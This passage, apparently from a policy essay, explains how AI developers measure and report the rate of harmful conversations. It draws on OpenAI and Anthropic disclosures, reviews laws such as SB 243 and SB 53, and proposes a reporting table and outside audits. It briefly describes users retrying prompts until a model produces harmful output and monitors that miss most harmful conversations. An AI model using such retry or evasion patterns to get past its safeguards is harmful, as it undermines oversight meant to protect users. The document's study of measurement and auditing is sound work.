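Lee and colleagues extended the method to students who took extra tests because they had symptoms or had met an infected person. These extra tests were only 1% to 2% of daily tests, but in simulations, treating them as scheduled tests made the older method's estimates much too high, and leaving them out made the estimates too low by even more. The new method was nearly unbiased because it uses the reason for each test. Lee and colleagues had no independent survey of the students to confirm its estimates for Ohio State.

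Developers also change what they are measuring:

- **Banned accounts.** A developer that bans an account after confirming a harmful conversation lowers the rate among the remaining accounts. If it checks accounts in rotation, it will get the same upward bias as Ohio State. It also has a problem the university didn't have, because it may not recognise a banned user who returns with a new account. One person who does this ten times adds ten to the number of banned accounts. Developers should record the date of each ban and the reason for each review.
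- **Retried prompts.** Suppose 100 people each keep asking for something harmful in new conversations until they succeed. If each attempt works 20% of the time, they will need about 500 conversations. If the developer halves the success rate to 10%, they will need about 1,000. The rate per attempt has halved, but the model has still produced 100 harmful outputs. In reality some people would give up, so the fix would do some good, but less than the rate per attempt suggests.
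- **Long agent runs.** If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of harm, a run of 20 steps has a 0.2% chance and a run of 2,000 steps has an 18% chance. The rate per run can therefore rise just because users assign longer tasks. If a monitor stops runs when it detects harm, the runs that reach their thousandth step have already passed many checks, like students who keep testing negative. The rate in late steps then says little about how the model would behave without the monitor.

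### What developers disclose now

The best-known figures on harm-related use come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They concern signs of distress among users, not harmful outputs:

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

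OpenAI did better than most developers by reporting shares of both users and messages, but its two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Readers therefore can't compare the two to find out how concentrated these messages are among a few users.

The post doesn't give N, T or C, or explain how OpenAI selected the conversations it measured. MyJoyOnline took N from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had given a figure of 800 million weekly users. That implies about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a newer figure of over 900 million users, but no new rates. Multiplying the new N by the old rate would assume that the rate hadn't changed.

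Judge errors could matter even more. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. But it doesn't publish the error rates or say whether it corrected for them. A judge that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce the 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania even if no messages showed signs of either.

OpenAI also reports how much the model's responses improved, but the figure depends heavily on which conversations it counts. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, it estimates that responses falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common in recent challenging conversations with users. On a test set of over 1,000 difficult conversations, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses, but their baseline was GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI warns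 that error rates on the test set are "not representative of average production traffic". It doesn't give the rate in ordinary use before or after the change, so the 65% drop could be from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to about 1%.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. If there is a right answer about whether a response is acceptable, one of two clinicians who disagree is wrong, so their average error rate was at least 11.5% to 14.5%. That is far too high for measuring anything rare.

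Anthropic publishes counts instead of rates. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024 and 690,000 for the next six months. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately* quotes a figure of 1.45 million for the six months after that. The count rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the previous figure, and Anthropic still did not publish the total number of accounts or reviews.

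The appeals data allow a rough check on wrongful bans. In the second half of 2025, users made 52,000 appeals, and 1,700 succeeded. If Anthropic decided the appeals correctly, at least 0.12% of the bans were wrong. If users who appealed were also at least as likely to have been wrongly banned as those who didn't, at most 3.3% were wrong. This second assumption is the equivalent of testing monotonicity. The check is possible because Anthropic published the numbers of bans, appeals and successful appeals.

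Anthropic describes its selection rule only in outline. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) names two channels, automated detection and user reports. To detect sexual images of children that users upload, Anthropic uses classifiers and hash matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known images. Hash matching can't find new images, so a count of hash matches alone would miss them.

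System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, rely heavily on selected test prompts. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming. This outlines the selection rule, but such a collection has no N. OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, cautioning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

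Two other disclosures from 2026 are closer to what outsiders need:

| Disclosure | N | T | C | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on users in distress | No | No | Only as shares | No |
| Anthropic's banned accounts | Not with the count | Not with the count | Yes | In outline |
| Anthropic's search of contractor chats | 133 million exchanges | 1,197 flagged, 62 read after removing known testing | None clearly concerning | Search by a model |
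| OpenAI's deployment simulation | Not needed for a rate | About 1.3 million conversations | Rates per 100,000 | Random, with listed exclusions |

The contractor search would be more informative with a random audit of the exchanges the model didn't flag. The simulation study already used random samples, which shows that a large developer can publish rates for specific kinds of misbehaviour without revealing anyone's conversations.

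### What the law requires

The main new AI laws require counts or descriptions of incidents, but not denominators. Starting in July 2027, California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report the number of users or conversations.

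Ten thousand referrals could come from an operator with a million users or one with fifty million. The count also measures how often the chatbot made a referral, not how many users needed one. An operator whose chatbot missed most suicidal users would report few referrals and might look safer than a more careful competitor.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report must include the date, a plain description and the reason the incident qualifies, but it doesn't have to include how much people used the model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the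 European Commission's AI Office, and has a related reporting duty for high-risk systems.

For events this rare and severe, a description of each one is more useful than a rate. A loss of control is worth investigating whether it happened once in a million agent runs or once in a billion. But we can't tell from incident reports whether models are becoming safer, because the number of incidents may rise simply as people use the models more. Regulators could easily fix this by also requiring reports to include the number of conversations and agent runs in the same period.

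The EU's Digital Services Act, an older law on online services, goes further in some ways. It requires companies to report how many moderation decisions they made and to give indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and error rate. Online platforms and search engines must also publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. These figures don't measure prevalence, because companies don't have to estimate how much illegal content they missed. The law also doesn't cover every AI service.

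### A minimal reporting table

Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah, who studied US states, recommended publishing cases, positivity and testing rates together for each county or municipality. Local reports at the time routinely gave only cases. Developers need to include a few more entries, as in the monthly report below for the running example, which uses the audit stratified by a model judge. The dates, exclusions and account figures are newly made up for this report.

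| Entry | Figures for June |
|---|---|
| Eligible population | 10,000,000 conversations from 500,000 accounts |
| Exclusions | 40,000 conversations by red-teamers and staff |
| Dates | Conversations from 1 to 30 June, labels final on 20 July; same model and flag thresholds throughout |
| Selection rule | Classifier score above the threshold, a match with a rule, or a user's report; reviewers read every flagged conversation once |
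| Reviews by channel | Classifier 12,000; rules 6,000; user reports 2,000 |
| Confirmed harmful by channel | Classifier 720; rules 120; user reports 160 |
| Confirmed harmful by definition | Weapon instructions 600; help with fraud 400 |
| Accounts | 350 with a confirmed harmful conversation, of which 300 banned during June |
| Random audit of unflagged conversations | 243 harmful among 1,000 that the judge called harmful; 1 harmful among 13,000 that it called harmless |
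| Size of each audit group | About 13,200 and 9,967,000 |
| Judge's error rates | Sensitivity about 81% (43% to 99%); specificity about 99.9% |
| Estimated total | 4,970 harmful conversations, or 0.05% (4,200 to 7,800) |

Anyone could recalculate the estimate from this table, or replace the developer's assumptions with their own. The interval for sensitivity is wide because it depends on the single harmful conversation among the 13,000. The accounts row also gives a rate per account. At least 0.07% of accounts had a harmful conversation that month.

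The developer needs to publish specific definitions, including what counts as help with fraud. If it changes a definition, it should label a sample of old conversations under the new one, so that readers can distinguish the effect of the new definition from a change in the model. A developer of agents should also publish the number of runs and steps.

### Privacy, attackers and trade secrets

Publishing totals for ten million conversations poses little risk to privacy, but publishing counts for small categories can pose more. If a report showed one harmful conversation about a rare topic in a small country, someone might guess who wrote it. The developer can combine small categories or publish them less often. Replacing small numbers with "fewer than ten" is a worse solution for rare harms, because it hides the big difference between zero cases and nine.

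The stronger privacy objection is to the audit itself, since reviewers have to read thousands of conversations by people who did nothing suspicious. The developer can remove names before review and limit who has access, though people often reveal who they are in what they write. Stratifying the audit also helps because reviewers then read far fewer conversations. Letting users opt out would protect them better, but people planning something harmful would be especially likely to opt out. I think a small audit is justified for serious harms if users know about it, though it still intrudes on their privacy.

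Attackers would learn little from an overall rate, but some details could help them. The table shows that the flags catch only about 20% of harmful conversations, which might encourage people to try to get harmful outputs. Exact thresholds and the wording of rules would help attackers much more, but readers only need to know which channels exist, whether reviewers read everything flagged, and when the rules changed. The developer could also delay publication by a few months, or give figures for the most sensitive categories only to a regulator.

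Some developers will want to keep N secret because it reveals how much business they have. They could publish percentages instead. In the example, reviewers read 0.2% of conversations, 5% of those were harmful, and, based on the audit, about 0.04% of the rest were too. The prevalence is then 5% × 0.2% + 0.04% × 99.8%, or 0.05%, and nobody can work out N as long as the developer also withholds T and C. The developer should still publish the number of labels in the audit, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit.

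A harder commercial problem is that careful measurement makes a developer look bad. With an audit, this developer reports 50 harmful conversations per 100,000. A competitor with an identical model and no audit could report only its confirmed rate of 10 per 100,000. Voluntary reporting therefore rewards companies for not auditing, which is a good argument for requiring every developer to fill in the same table.

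### What outside evaluators could check

Readers also have to trust that the figures are true. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's systems could recount the eligible conversations from server records, confirm the exclusions, draw a new random sample and label it without seeing the developer's labels.

A small sample of unflagged conversations would be a weak check. Suppose the developer claimed that its flags had missed 1,000 harmful conversations, but they had actually missed 4,000. In 10,000 random unflagged conversations, the evaluator would expect to find one harmful conversation if the claim were true and four if the flags had missed 4,000. Finding four or more would be good evidence against the claim, since that would happen only 2% of the time if the claim were true. But even if the flags had missed 4,000, the evaluator would find that many only 57% of the time.

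The evaluator could work more efficiently by running the model judge again on all the unflagged conversations and reading 1,000 of those it calls harmful. About 243 would actually be harmful, which scales up to around 3,200 missed conversations, enough to disprove the claim. This wouldn't catch a developer that understated only the harm its judge can't recognise, so the evaluator should also check how the developer drew and labelled its sample of conversations the judge didn't call harmful.

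Evaluators can't check conversations that the developer has deleted or never stored, and a developer that knows the inspection date could tighten its filters beforehand. Evaluators should therefore choose the sampling dates themselves, after the month ends. They also need the right to publish the counts and any disagreement about them, even if the developer can remove private or dangerous details. Without that right, readers would only learn about the checks that the developer passed.
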